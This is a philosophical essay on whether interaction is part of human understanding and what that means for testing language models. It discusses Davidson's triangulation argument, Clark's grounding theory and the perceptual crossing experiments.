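# Is interaction part of human understanding, and how should language models be tested for understanding?

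## What it would mean for interaction to be part of understanding

People learn their first language by talking with others, and most of what they later say and hear is part of an interaction with someone else. Some philosophers, psychologists and linguists hold that such interaction is part of understanding itself. Others hold that understanding is a capacity of the individual, which interaction only helps to build or apply. The dispute is older than language models, the computer programs that learn to predict text and now converse with users, but it affects how researchers should test those programs for understanding.

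Suppose Ana is cooking and asks Ben to hand her the blue bowl. There are two on the shelf, so Ben asks, "Which one?" Ana says she wants the one with the chipped rim, and he hands it to her. Perhaps Ben came to understand her in his own head. He had two candidates, and the conversation only gave him the information to rule one out. Or perhaps the understanding happened between the two of them. If Ana had not noticed the second bowl and had neither in particular in mind, there was nothing definite for Ben to understand until his question made her choose.

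### Three roles for interaction

De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguished contextual, enabling and constitutive roles that interaction might play in understanding other people, which includes understanding what they say. Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2012), in *The interactive brain hypothesis*, explained the distinction with a jigsaw puzzle. Better lighting changes how efficiently someone solves the puzzle. Lighting is a contextual factor because varying it changes the result, but the result could come about without it. Ben's chance to ask a question is a contextual factor if he could have picked the right bowl without asking, say by following Ana's eyes, but more slowly or with more mistakes.

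An enabling condition is something the result could not happen without. Some enabling conditions are historical, such as having learned to handle puzzle pieces, and others are contemporaneous, such as being able to tell shapes and colours apart by sight. Ben's childhood conversations are a historical enabling condition if nobody can learn the word "bowl" without conversation. Ana's answer is a contemporaneous one if Ben could not have worked out which bowl she wanted from anything else in the kitchen.

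A constitutive element is part of the thing itself. *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research* (Overgaard and Michael, 2015) quotes and criticises the 2010 definition, which says that such an element must be present in the same time frame as the phenomenon and that "the set of all constitutive elements is the phenomenon itself". In the jigsaw example, fitting one piece to another is the obvious candidate for a constitutive element. In the kitchen example, the claim would be that the understanding Ana and Ben reached consists partly of the asking and the rephrasing, much as a handshake consists partly of the other person's hand.

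Evidence for one role does not establish the next. Suppose that in 100 such kitchens the listener may ask questions, and fetches the right bowl in 95 of them. In another 100 the listener must keep silent, and succeeds in 70. Guessing between two bowls would give only 50 successes, so some of the silent listeners must have understood, and asking looks like a contextual factor. If the silent listeners had succeeded in only 50, there would be a good case for calling asking an enabling condition, but the constitutive claim would still be open. Ben also fails when the kitchen light is off, yet nobody takes the light to be part of his understanding. The requirement of a shared time frame excludes his childhood conversations, which ended long ago, but not the light.

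The constitutive claim therefore needs an argument about what counts as understanding, as well as experiments showing that performance collapses when something is removed. Overgaard and Michael suggest asking whether the proposed part plays a central role in how people form their judgements. Herschbach (2012) prefers to treat social interaction as a setting that shapes cognition rather than as a part of it. Schönherr (2016), in *What's so Special About Interaction in Social Cognition?*, repeats Herschbach's question of how a social interaction could be a component of a neural mechanism. Di Paolo and De Jaegher could answer that a cognitive performance is different from the mechanisms that support it, just as winning a car race is different from having a powerful engine. Interaction could then be part of the performance without being part of anyone's brain. This reply works only if understanding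 is a performance, and an individualist will say that it is one of the supporting mechanisms.

### Three questions that run together

Much of the confusion about interaction and understanding comes from treating an answer to one of three questions as an answer to another. The questions are whether people need interaction to learn a language, whether interaction improves understanding during a conversation, and whether interaction is part of understanding itself.

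Interactionists and the theorists they criticize disagree less about learning than their rhetoric suggests. Clark (1996), in *Using language*, calls face-to-face conversation the cradle of language use, and few would disagree. Overgaard and Michael show that the criticized theorists, who credit children with something like a theory of other minds or a skill of simulating them, also think social interaction plays a large part in developing these abilities. If these theorists are right, interaction is at least an important influence on development, and perhaps a historical enabling condition, but this doesn't tell us what the developed ability consists in.

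Whether interaction is part of understanding during a conversation is a question for experiment, and the answer may differ from case to case. Overgaard and Michael accept that taking part often helps people to read one another. They add that a bystander to a heated argument may notice one person's sadness when the other person arguing misses it. They also cite evidence that people recognise joy and anger more readily when the other person is looking straight at them, but fear and sadness more readily when the other person is looking away. Some social understanding does not require interaction at the time. Most children of five or older pass the standard false-belief test as onlookers, watching a story and predicting what a character with outdated information will do.

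Only the question of what understanding consists in divides interactionism from individualism.

### Interactionism and individualism

Interactionism about language is the view that communicative interaction is a constitutive part of at least some human understanding. In communicative interaction, each party can respond to the other and so change what the other does next. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2013), in *Enactivism is not interactionism*, complained that critics had dropped a similar qualifier from their view, turning a claim about some cases into a claim about all of them. They had argued that some forms of social understanding require interactive factors, not that such factors suffice for every form, and they rejected the broader claim and the name "interactionism" that went with it. Dingemanse, Milton and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single Mindedness*, argue similarly that interaction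 "co-constitutes" cognition, and contrast this position with the habit of studying people in isolation because interaction complicates the results.

The best support for this view is the version of the kitchen story in which Ana had no particular bowl in mind. She and Ben settled what "the blue bowl" meant during the exchange, not beforehand. *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition* argues that in some cases people establish a new shared meaning in the interaction itself, in a way that processes inside a single brain could not. De Jaegher and Di Paolo's wider theory, participatory sense-making, gives special weight to breakdowns and recoveries between people, and "Which one?" is a very small breakdown. But an individualist can say that Ben's question caused Ana to form an intention, that her answer caused Ben to recognise it, and that each of these states belonged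 to one person.

Individualism is the view that understanding is a capacity or state of one individual, and that interaction is at most its context or something that enables it. The best argument for this view is that an onlooker can understand as well as a participant. Suppose Clara is at the kitchen table, reading the paper and half listening. She says nothing and changes nothing, but she knows as well as Ben does which bowl Ana wants. If she has the same understanding without interacting, it is hard to see how interaction could be part of it. Overgaard and Michael observe that theatre and film would be much duller if people could not perceive the feelings of those they are not interacting with. Schönherr borrows a case from the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in which two people lift a stroller onto a bus. The helper can infer the other's goal from his own, since the two must match for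 the lift to succeed, but a passer-by who knows one person's goal can infer the other's just as well. Participants may be more attentive and motivated, but on Schönherr's view they have no advantage in principle.

Interactionists can answer that Clara benefits from work that Ana and Ben did, and that she learned to follow conversation by taking part in it for years. Both points are fair, but they give interaction an enabling role in Clara's understanding, which individualists can accept. To show that it does more than this, interactionists need to find a difference between what Clara understands and what Ben understands. Clark and his colleagues looked for such a difference when they compared listeners who could reply with listeners who could only overhear.

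The careful versions of the two views differ little. Overgaard and Michael, the critics, allow that interaction may be constitutive in some cases, provided that it works alongside individual processes. They resist the stronger claim, which De Jaegher and colleagues made in 2010, that interaction can sometimes replace individual processes.

### Common ground and two kinds of grounding

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of what Ana and Ben were doing. It starts from common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take themselves to know or believe in common. Ana and Ben's common ground includes English, the kitchen they can both see, and whatever they have already said to each other. In her request, Ana wrongly assumed that "the blue bowl" would be enough to pick out one object.

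In conversational grounding, people keep their common ground up to date by giving and seeking evidence that the listener has understood. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a recorded exchange in which a man, Alan, asks a woman, Barbara, whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On their analysis, Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he first uttered it. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The listener may have failed to notice the utterance, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard it correctly, or understood what the speaker meant. Barbara's echo suggests that she had understood the beginning of the question but had only heard the end.

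People can give evidence that they understand by nodding, saying "uh huh", making a next remark that fits, or continuing to pay attention. A fitting remark also moves the conversation forward, so people do not have to keep acknowledging each other's acknowledgements.

Perfect understanding is out of reach, so the parties stop when they mutually believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". For the bowl, a description that distinguishes it from its neighbour is enough. A telephone number requires more. In the British directory-enquiry calls that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number word for word over 70 per cent of the time. The medium also matters. A letter-writer cannot see a puzzled look, and the reader of an email has to imagine the context in which it was written, but writers can revise before they send and readers can reread.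 *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) applies the theory to AI assistants that carry memories from one session to the next.

Clark's theory partly supports interactionism. He compares using language to waltzing, a joint action that two dancers produce by coordinating their individual steps. Asking a question is joint in the same sense, since Barbara's acceptance is part of Alan's having asked her. But the theory treats understanding as one of the states a listener can be in. Alan and Barbara look for evidence that she is in that state, which implies that she can understand him before he finds out that she does. *AI and World Models* (2026) adopts a fully individualist reading and gives each person in a conversation a separate mental representation of the common ground. An interactionist could reply that "sufficient for current purposes" refers to what two people are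 doing together, so examining Barbara alone would never show whether she had met that standard.

Symbol grounding is a different matter, despite the name. It is the connection between words and things in the world, such as between "bowl" and bowls. Ana and Ben both had that connection and still had to work out which bowl she meant. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes several senses of symbol grounding: contact with things through perception and action, reliable channels of information from the world, and participation in a community whose members give one another reasons. The last is close to the interactionist's concerns, but it is about how words get their meaning, not whether a listener has understood a particular remark.

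### Why language models sharpen the dispute

A language model is a neural network whose adjustable values number in the billions or more. Developers train it on enormous collections of text from the web and books by making it predict a hidden part of a passage, and it gradually becomes a detailed statistical model of how words go together (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*). They then usually train it further so that its output better matches what users want. When a user sends a message, the model generates a reply piece by piece, with the conversation so far as part of its input. Researchers in the field were split in a 2022 survey reported in the same paper, with 51 per cent of 480 respondents agreeing that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense.

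While it learns from that text, a model is in Clara's position. Reporters wrote for newspaper readers and people on forums wrote for one another, and the model cannot ask any of them what they meant. Once people are using the model, it is in Ben's position. For an individualist, the main question is what capacity the training produced, and conversation is one way to bring it out. An interactionist has to decide whether a conversation with a model is the right sort of exchange. It meets the plain definition of communicative interaction, since the user's message changes the model's reply and the reply changes what the user writes next. Di Paolo and De Jaegher define social interaction more strictly, as an engagement between autonomous agents who regulate it together, and whether a model is autonomous in their sense is open to argument.

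*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) sets an even stricter requirement. It argues that in an exchange between a person and a model, only the person judges whether an output is correct, and only people answer for the consequences. Making a claim in the full sense means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge the claim and impose sanctions for it. Greater capability would not give a model that position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could. No behaviour could prove that a model held it, even if the model asked "Which one?" at every right moment and handed over the right bowl each time.

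## Davidson's argument that thought and meaning need a second person

Ana and Ben could already talk and think when they worked out which bowl she wanted. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone becomes able to talk and think at all. He argued that a creature that had never communicated with another could not mean anything by the sounds it made and could not have any beliefs. He thought that triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses, makes both meaning and belief possible. He developed the argument over about fifteen years in essays later collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001).

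### Belief and the possibility of being wrong

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson starts with surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, he must believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Being startled by a loud noise requires no belief at all. Davidson also held that having one belief requires having many others. For example, a dog barking up an oak tree after a cat believes the cat is in the tree only if it also believes many other things about trees and cats. He thought nobody could have so many beliefs without being open to surprise about some of them. He concluded that anyone who has beliefs has the idea that the world may differ from what they believe.

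Davidson next claims that only communication in language can supply this idea. He admitted that he did not know how to prove this, but offered an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground can tell in which direction an object lies, but not how far away it is. With a second point of view, the two lines of sight cross at the object and fix its distance. The other creature provides the second point of view, and language is the base line between the two. Ludwig (2011) notes in *Triangulation Triangulated* that triangulation enters Davidson's work here as an analogy from surveying. The analogy is awkward for his purpose because a surveyor who is free to walk can take both bearings alone.

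### What a lone creature's cry is about

In "The Second Person" (1992) and "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), Davidson replaces the analogy with an argument. He assumes that, in the simplest cases, whatever typically causes a thought determines what it is about. Philosophers call this perceptual externalism. But every thought has many typical causes, so the assumption alone doesn't settle which of them the thought is about.

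Suppose a creature that has never met another cries out whenever a cow comes into view. Each time, light bounces off the cow into the creature's eye, an image forms on the retina, and a signal travels to the brain. The cow, the light and the image all help cause the cry, so any of them could be what the creature is responding to. Davidson thought that if we had to choose, we would have more reason to pick the image than the cow, because the image always produces the cry, while the cow produces it only when the creature can see properly.

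Suppose that one misty evening a horse throws a cow-shaped image on the creature's retina, and the creature cries out. The cry is a mistake if it is about cows, but not if it is about images of that shape. On Davidson's view, nothing about the creature settles which it is about, so nothing makes the cry right or wrong. Without a second creature, he wrote, "there can be no answer to the question", by which he meant more than that an observer would have trouble finding one.

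One uncertainty, which Davidson called distance, is how far back along the causal chain the relevant cause lies. The other, which he called width, is how much of the cause matters. Even if the cry is about something out in the field, it could be about the cow, its hide, its shape, or any large animal.

We can now add a second creature, which stamps its foot when it sees a cow. Different light reaches each creature and forms a separate image on its retina, but the two chains of causes meet at the cow. Each creature also notices the other's signal and learns that it goes with cows. Width depends on what the two creatures find alike. If both respond in the same way to black cows and brown cows, and neither responds to an empty field, their shared way of sorting things determines which aspect of the cause is relevant. Davidson therefore held that a creature can speak a language only if there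 are others enough like it.

The companion also makes error possible. The first creature has learned to expect a cow when it hears the stamp, but sometimes it will hear the stamp and find no cow. On the misty evening, it cries out and its companion, standing closer to the horse, does nothing. Davidson thought that such mismatches give the ideas of truth and error something to apply to. The mismatch doesn't show which creature is wrong, though, and he did not think that agreement makes a thing true.

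Davidson did not count any of this as thought. Fish in a school react to one another's movements, and some monkeys have separate alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, but he did not think either had beliefs. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, uses Davidson's example of two lionesses that hunt a gazelle while watching each other, and calls this primitive triangulation. Davidson argued that thought requires each creature to know that the other has the same object in mind, and that they can know this only by talking to each other.

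### An interpreter instead of a community

Davidson credited Ludwig Wittgenstein with the link between error and other people. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarked that any course of action can be made to fit some rule, which might mean that nothing counts as breaking one. He also held that thinking one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it, and concluded that nobody can obey a rule "privately". In *Davidson's Wittgenstein*, Hossein Khani reads much of Davidson's later work as an attempt to preserve this distinction between what seems right to a speaker and what is right.

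Saul Kripke gave the problem an arithmetical form in 1982. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers all fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked to combine 68 and 57, she should say 125 if she has meant addition all along and 5 if she has meant quus. Her past answers don't settle which she meant. Kripke argued that her dispositions don't either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that any further rule she cites to explain what she meant is open to the same doubt. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about her settles the matter and turns to the community, whose members say that she is adding when she answers as they would. Ludwig, in *Davidson and Wittgenstein*, doubts that Wittgenstein held this. He takes the lesson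 to be that training in a shared custom lets people grasp a rule without interpreting it. On both readings, a speaker gets things right by going on as others do.

Davidson rejected that standard. He said that if the world had only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English, they could still come to understand each other while following different rules. His mother kept a record of how he talked at the age of three. Nobody else in the family talked that way, but he and his mother understood each other. On this view, a speaker needs an interpreter but doesn't need to share conventions with anyone. She makes a mistake when she speaks in a way that doesn't get her understood as she intended. By this test, Ana failed when she said "the blue bowl", although her English was correct.

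This account of mistakes does not yet show that language must be social. Davidson conceded that there might be a way, not involving other people, to distinguish meaning something from only seeming to mean it. The triangulation argument is supposed to rule out that possibility.

### Could one person do the work of two?

Claudine Verheggen, the argument's most persistent defender, began as a critic. In *Davidson's second person* (1997), she argued that Davidson had not established his conclusion but had supplied much of the material for a better argument. Her own version, set out in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller* (Verheggen, 2020), relies mainly on the problem of width. She had already said in her 2017 article that distance is not a real problem, since one can rightly describe a solitary animal as reacting to things around it. If she is right, we don't need a second creature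 to say that the first is reacting to something in the field and not to its retina. By setting distance aside, she gives up the more intuitive half of Davidson's case.

The remaining question is which aspect of the thing in the field the creature's cry is about. Verheggen argues that speakers must settle this themselves, by treating some causes as the same and others as different. To do so, they must be able to distinguish what seems the same from what is the same. Two speakers can do this because they can disagree and resolve the disagreement in a way that neither controls. If a creature were solitary, only its own judgment would ever settle what is the same. So speakers acquire the idea of an objective world while fixing what their words mean, and they cannot do either without another speaker.

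The natural objection is that one person can check herself over time. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, points out that someone alone can recheck a calculation when relying on it causes trouble, or change her mind when new evidence comes in. She can look at a table, turn away and look again, or touch it. The lone creature in the mist could walk up to the shape and hear it neigh.

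Verheggen had considered a case of this kind, in which a solitary forager returns to a bush and finds no blackberries. The forager might decide that she was wrong to expect berries, or that this is a different bush. Verheggen argued that whichever she decides will be right according to her, so she has not learned the difference between being right and seeming right. Two foragers who disagree about the bush, however, have to work out an answer between them. Ludwig replied that wrong decisions have consequences for anyone who acts on them. If a forager wrongly persuades herself that the full bush is round the next bend, she will walk there and stay hungry. He added that disagreement helps two foragers only if they already understand that one of them may be mistaken, and that if we grant them this understanding, we should grant it to the solitary forager too.

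Verheggen answers that her argument is a reductio. She assumes that the solitary forager has thoughts, argues that she could not then acquire the idea of objectivity, and concludes that the forager has no thoughts after all. The same procedure leads to no contradiction with two speakers. But this depends on the claim that a solitary person is answerable only to herself, which the empty bush gives us reason to doubt. Two people can also agree on a convenient story. Verheggen replies that once they have fixed what their words mean, whether they are right depends on the world. It is hard to see why the same could not be true of one person who sticks to her own past usage. Ludwig seems to me to have the stronger case on this point.

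His main objection uses two castaways. Robin is an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary person, formed by chance on a desert island out of sand, sea water and coconuts. She appears to build a shelter, pick berries and arrange stones on the beach to spell "HELP". A second duplicate, Friday, forms at the same time on another island. The two meet and seem to argue about whether they have been to a certain bush before. Suppose that Robin's behaviour alone does not settle whether she uses "bush" to mean bushes or only the surfaces of bushes. Then Friday's behaviour does not settle what he means by the word either. Interpreting both castaways as talking about surfaces fits their conversation as well as interpreting both as talking about bushes, so the conversation rules out neither interpretation. If Robin alone has no definite thoughts, then adding Friday does not give her any.

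Verheggen makes two replies. The first is that the Robin example begs the question, because Ludwig imagines a creature whose sounds we can readily interpret as English without explaining how they came to mean anything. Ludwig was careful, though, to say only that Robin appears to do these things. Her second reply is more fundamental. Ludwig watches the castaways from outside and asks which interpretation fits, but she argues that watching can't settle which aspect of a thing a word picks out. The participants settle that themselves, and an interpreter has to join them.

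This protects the argument, but if only people who already think and speak can see the difference that a second person makes, the argument cannot show a sceptic how two creatures solve a problem that one creature alone cannot. Verheggen accepts that the account is circular in this way. She says that it states necessary conditions for meaning and doesn't try to explain meaning in terms of anything simpler. But Ludwig disputes that a second person is necessary.

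They also disagree about the argument's starting assumption. Ludwig observes that the argument assumes something else must determine what thoughts are about, when it might be a basic fact that thoughts are about things. Verheggen thinks this gives up on explanation too early. Neither has a decisive argument, and a reader who shares Ludwig's doubt need not take up the triangulation argument at all.

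Ludwig ends by suggesting, as a compromise, that if Robin does have thoughts, Davidson could keep nearly everything he wanted by saying that a thinker must be able to communicate with others, whether or not she ever has. An individualist could easily accept this, because the ability would belong to Robin alone.

### Swampman and the castaway

If Davidson's argument succeeds, a thinker must have communicated with someone in the past, but need not be doing so now. The Robinson Crusoe he declared impossible was one who had never communicated with anyone. In a later remark that Verheggen quotes, he required a causal history that leads back, "directly or indirectly, to triangular experiences". That history need not include every object a person can think about, since one can learn from books what a guanaco is. Verheggen describes meaning something by a word as a capacity that speakers retain by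 using it and may lose through disuse, as people forget how to ski.

Davidson made the point more sharply in his best-known thought experiment, from "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson claimed that Swampman recognises nobody, because he has never met anybody, and means nothing by "house", because he did not learn the sound in circumstances that would give it a meaning. In a footnote, Davidson added that an accidental or artificial origin would not prevent a thing from thinking, but Swampman would first need time to acquire a history.

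On Davidson's view, a castaway who talked with other people for thirty years and now lives alone still understands English. Swampman does not understand it on his first afternoon, even though his friends answer him and he adjusts what he says to their answers. So on this view, present interaction is not necessary for understanding and, at the start, is not sufficient for it either. Swampman's brain is just like Davidson's, so it has everything that lessons would have put there, but he lacks a past that would make his words about something.

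Many people will take this verdict as a reason to reject the theory. Robin is in effect another Swampman, and Ludwig would interpret her much as he would anyone else, with allowances for words such as names that depend on a history she doesn't have. The verdict also creates a problem for testing, because if Davidson is right, no examination of what Swampman says or does on his first day could reveal that he understands nothing. The same problem arises for language models, which also have an unusual history.

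The argument would then make interaction a historical enabling condition, one of the three roles it might play. Davidson wanted somewhat more, insisting in "Epistemology Externalized" that a teacher is more than one of the causes of a child's thoughts about cows. Many things cause the child's response, but the child's thought is about the cow because teacher and child both respond to it. Past interaction would thus help determine which thought the child has, but that does not make it part of the thought. Similarly, a banknote is genuine because of where it was printed, but the printing press is not part of the banknote. Davidson himself held that thoughts are states of a person's body, which we identify partly by their relations to things outside it, and an individualist can agree.

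The interactionist's best opportunity is the child's first lessons. Davidson described triangulation as a performance that gives language its content, and denied that the learner is grasping a meaning already there. Hossein Khani quotes him as saying that the learner is present at a "meaning baptism". During those lessons the interaction and the child's first understanding do occur together, as the definition of a constitutive element requires. But the understanding remains after the lessons end, as a name remains after a baptism. Ben's lessons ended long ago, so the argument gives no reason to count his question to Ana as part of his understanding of her. Clara, listening from behind her newspaper, has the kind of history the argument requires just as much as Ben does.

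## An experiment in which two people find each other by touch

Davidson's argument is about a thinker's past conversations. To show that interaction is part of understanding as it happens, an interactionist needs a case in which two people together succeed at something that looks like understanding, although neither has the ability it seems to require. Many interactionists think perceptual crossing is such a case. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) reported this experiment in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*. Two people who cannot see or hear each other try to work out from pulses on a fingertip when they have met.

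### One line and three things to touch

Suppose Ana and Ben are the players. They sit blindfolded in separate rooms. Each has one hand on a computer mouse and a finger of the other hand on a pad of small pins. The mouse moves a marker along an invisible line, 600 pixels long, whose ends join to form a circle. The pins rise whenever the marker passes over something, and they are either up or down, so everything on the line feels the same.

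When Ana touches Ben's marker, both of them feel a pulse. She can also touch a fixed object that only she can feel, or a lure that stays 50 pixels to one side of Ben's marker and so copies his movements exactly. When she touches the lure, only she feels a pulse. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares touching the partner's marker to looking into the eyes of someone who is looking back, and touching the lure to looking at someone who is looking away.

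The experimenters told the players that they would encounter a fixed object, a moving object and their partner, but not how the moving object worked. The players were to click the mouse when they thought they had met their partner. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) reports that, across ten pairs, 66 per cent of clicks followed pulses from the partner, 23 per cent followed pulses from the moving object, and 11 per cent followed pulses from the fixed object. People seem able to tell a person from a perfect copy of that person's movements.

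But the partner also caused most of the pulses, so even a player who clicked at random would have clicked on the partner more than on anything else.

| Source of the pulse | Share of pulses | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Lure | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

If players had clicked without regard to what they were touching, every figure in the last column would be about 1. If they felt 1,000 pulses and clicked 100 times, these ratios mean that they clicked after 66 of the 520 pulses from the partner (13 per cent), 23 of the 150 from the lure (15 per cent), and 11 of the 330 from the fixed object (3 per cent). So players could tell that the fixed object was not a person, but they were about as likely to click after a pulse from the lure as after one from the partner. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014),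 in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, note that the difference between partner and lure was not statistically significant. Players still clicked on the partner more often than on the lure because they felt more pulses from the partner, a result Lenay and Stewart describe by saying that "the individuals fail whereas the collective action succeeds".

### How the pair succeeds

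People feeling for something they can't see tend to cross it, notice the pulse, and turn back to cross it again. Ana does this with everything she meets. If she has met the fixed object, she finds it in the same place each time, recognises that it is the fixed object, and moves on.

If Ana has met the lure, she turns back, but Ben has felt nothing and has no reason to turn. He keeps searching and the lure moves with him, so Ana usually loses it.

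If she has met Ben's marker, both feel the pulse and turn back. They meet again, feel another pulse and turn back again. The two markers swing back and forth across each other, and may drift along the line together. Lenay and Stewart call this an attractor, meaning a pattern that the pair's movements tend to settle into and stay in.

Players mostly clicked when they had felt many pulses in the previous two seconds from something they could not locate at one spot. This rule identifies a partner, but it would also lead a player to click on a lure that stayed nearby. If Ben were sweeping back and forth over his fixed object, the lure would sweep back and forth 50 pixels away, and if Ana were near the lure, she would probably click on it. The rule works because such coincidences are rare. Ben's search keeps him close to Ana once they have met, and at other times it usually moves the lure away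 from her.

Anyone who looked only at where the clicks landed would credit each player with an ability that neither of them had shown.

### Participatory sense-making

The theory that made this result important to philosophers comes from De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that living things find meaning in the world by acting on it, rather than by first building an inner picture of it and then deciding what it means to them. A sponge, for example, is soft to a hand that squeezes it, but solid ground to an ant. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this sense-making. People make sense of things through their movements, including their utterances. When people interact, their movements become coordinated, so their sense-making can become coordinated too. In participatory sense-making, this coordination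 affects how each person makes sense of things, and may let them make sense of something in a way neither could alone. It ranges from an interaction that slightly alters what each person is doing to an activity that the two fully share.

On this theory, an interaction can also develop in ways that neither participant intends. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may step to the same side, then both step to the other, prolonging the encounter they are trying to end. De Jaegher and Di Paolo also give an example from a video call with a slight delay. One person praises a presentation. Hearing no reply, she anticipates disagreement and adds, "If you're into that kind of work." The other person, who may have shared her enthusiasm at first, now gives a lukewarm answer. Neither of them set out to tone down the praise. De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that the interaction, and not just the two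 individuals, created the meaning.

Perceptual crossing resembles the corridor, except that the players want to stay together. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher used it in a 2010 paper as evidence that interaction can be constitutive of social cognition. They argued that the players find each other because their mutual encounter is stable. Neither player can distinguish a person from a lure, so such an ability can't explain their success. The interaction therefore seems to achieve what psychologists would have expected a mechanism inside each player to achieve. If telling people from things is part of social cognition, then in this case the interaction is too.

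### Objections to the constitutive reading

Michael and Overgaard (2012), in *Interaction and social cognition*, prefer to describe the interaction as scaffolding, which simplifies the task so that an easy judgement will do. Similarly, a cook who always keeps the salt on the left and the sugar on the right doesn't need to taste them to tell them apart, but the shelf only makes her judgement easier and isn't part of it. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami describe a related worry, that a player who clicked automatically at regular intervals would have had much the same success. The figures in the table largely support this. Clicking after randomly chosen pulses would put 52 per cent of clicks on the partner. Players actually achieved 66 per cent, and they gained the difference by avoiding the fixed object. If we count only the partner and the lure, the partner caused 78 per cent of the pulses but received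 74 per cent of the clicks.

Schönherr objects that the outcome is entirely predictable from what each player feels and each player's habit of turning back. The two players' contributions together explain it, though neither is enough alone. Individualists don't deny that what two people achieve together depends on both of them. An interactionist can reply that something may be predictable from its parts and still consist of them, as a handshake does. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Schönherr has refuted the constitutive claim. But the experiment was supposed to support that claim by producing something individual contributions could not explain, and Schönherr is right that it did not.

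Herschbach (2012), in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, argues that enactivists don't clearly separate enabling conditions from constitutive elements, and so risk the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is inferring that something is part of a cognitive process because it is in close causal contact with it. He prefers to explain cognition by identifying mechanisms and the levels at which they work. Applied to perceptual crossing, this approach would distinguish two mechanisms. One keeps the pair together. Its parts are the two people, and their interaction is how those parts work together. The other is the mechanism by which Ana judges that she has met something mobile. Its parts are her own senses, movements and brain, and the interaction is the setting in which it works.

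An enactivist will ask why we should locate the cognition in Ana when only the pair separates people from lures. The answer may be that nobody in the experiment is telling people from lures. The pair's movements may separate partners from lures much as a sieve separates gravel from sand without recognising either.

Overgaard and Michael present interactionists with a dilemma. Standard theories try to explain how people identify what others believe, want or feel. Interactionists can accept that this needs explaining and add interaction to the explanation, or they can say that researchers have been trying to explain the wrong thing. If they take the first option, the mutual turning back becomes one more source of evidence for an individual judgement. An individualist can easily accept that, since Ana may simply infer that something which keeps coming back to her is probably a person. If they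 take the second option, they need to explain how two people stay in contact, and that explanation does not compete with theories of how people identify one another's mental states.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo would choose the second option. They complain that psychologists treat a narrow problem, working out a stranger's intentions from a distance, as the whole of social understanding. This has some merit as a criticism of what psychologists choose to study. But the constitutive claim, that interaction is part of understanding, also requires that staying in contact with someone be a way of understanding them, and the experiment supports the claim only if we already assume that it is.

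Schönherr and Westra (2019), in *Beyond 'Interaction'*, find a similar assumption in the enactivists' definition of social interaction, which requires an interaction to acquire its own autonomy. Anyone who accepts this definition has already conceded much of what is in dispute. Schönherr and Westra propose a neutral definition, under which conscious human beings interact when they knowingly and jointly regulate their influence on one another. They also argue that in many experiments people's belief that they are interacting produces the effect, whether or not the belief is true. This doesn't explain perceptual crossing very well, because Ana believes throughout that she has a partner, but the markers stay together only when Ben really is responding to her.

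### Later versions that asked about awareness

If players could learn to recognise their partners, we could no longer say that the interaction had no effect on their judgements. Lenay and Stewart replaced the pulses with sounds. Each of the three things on the line had its own sound (a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell), and after two minutes the players had to say which sound belonged to which thing. By the fourth session, 17 out of 20 players identified their partner's sound, compared with about 10 expected from guessing between the two moving things. Froese and colleagues object that players needed only to notice which moving thing's sound they heard more often, so the sounds, rather than the interaction, may have allowed them to recognise their partners.

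In their own experiment, Froese and colleagues went back to identical pulses and changed the instructions. They told 17 pairs of players that they were teams and asked them to help each other. Each player could click once in a one-minute trial, and the team gained a point for a right click and lost one for a wrong click. Players clicked after 1.17 per cent of their contacts with the partner, 0.65 per cent of those with the lure, and 0.20 per cent of those with the fixed object. Individual players now distinguished their partners from the lures, though far from perfectly.

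They seem to have done it partly by taking turns, with one player moving while the other kept still. On a scale from 0 to 1, turn-taking in the ten seconds before a click averaged 0.23 when both players clicked correctly in a trial, and 0.14 when only one did. The players also rated how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (a clear experience). Their ratings after correct clicks averaged 3.11 if the partner had also clicked correctly, and 2.75 if not. Froese and colleagues took the results to support the view that interaction can partly constitute both the judgement and the experience.

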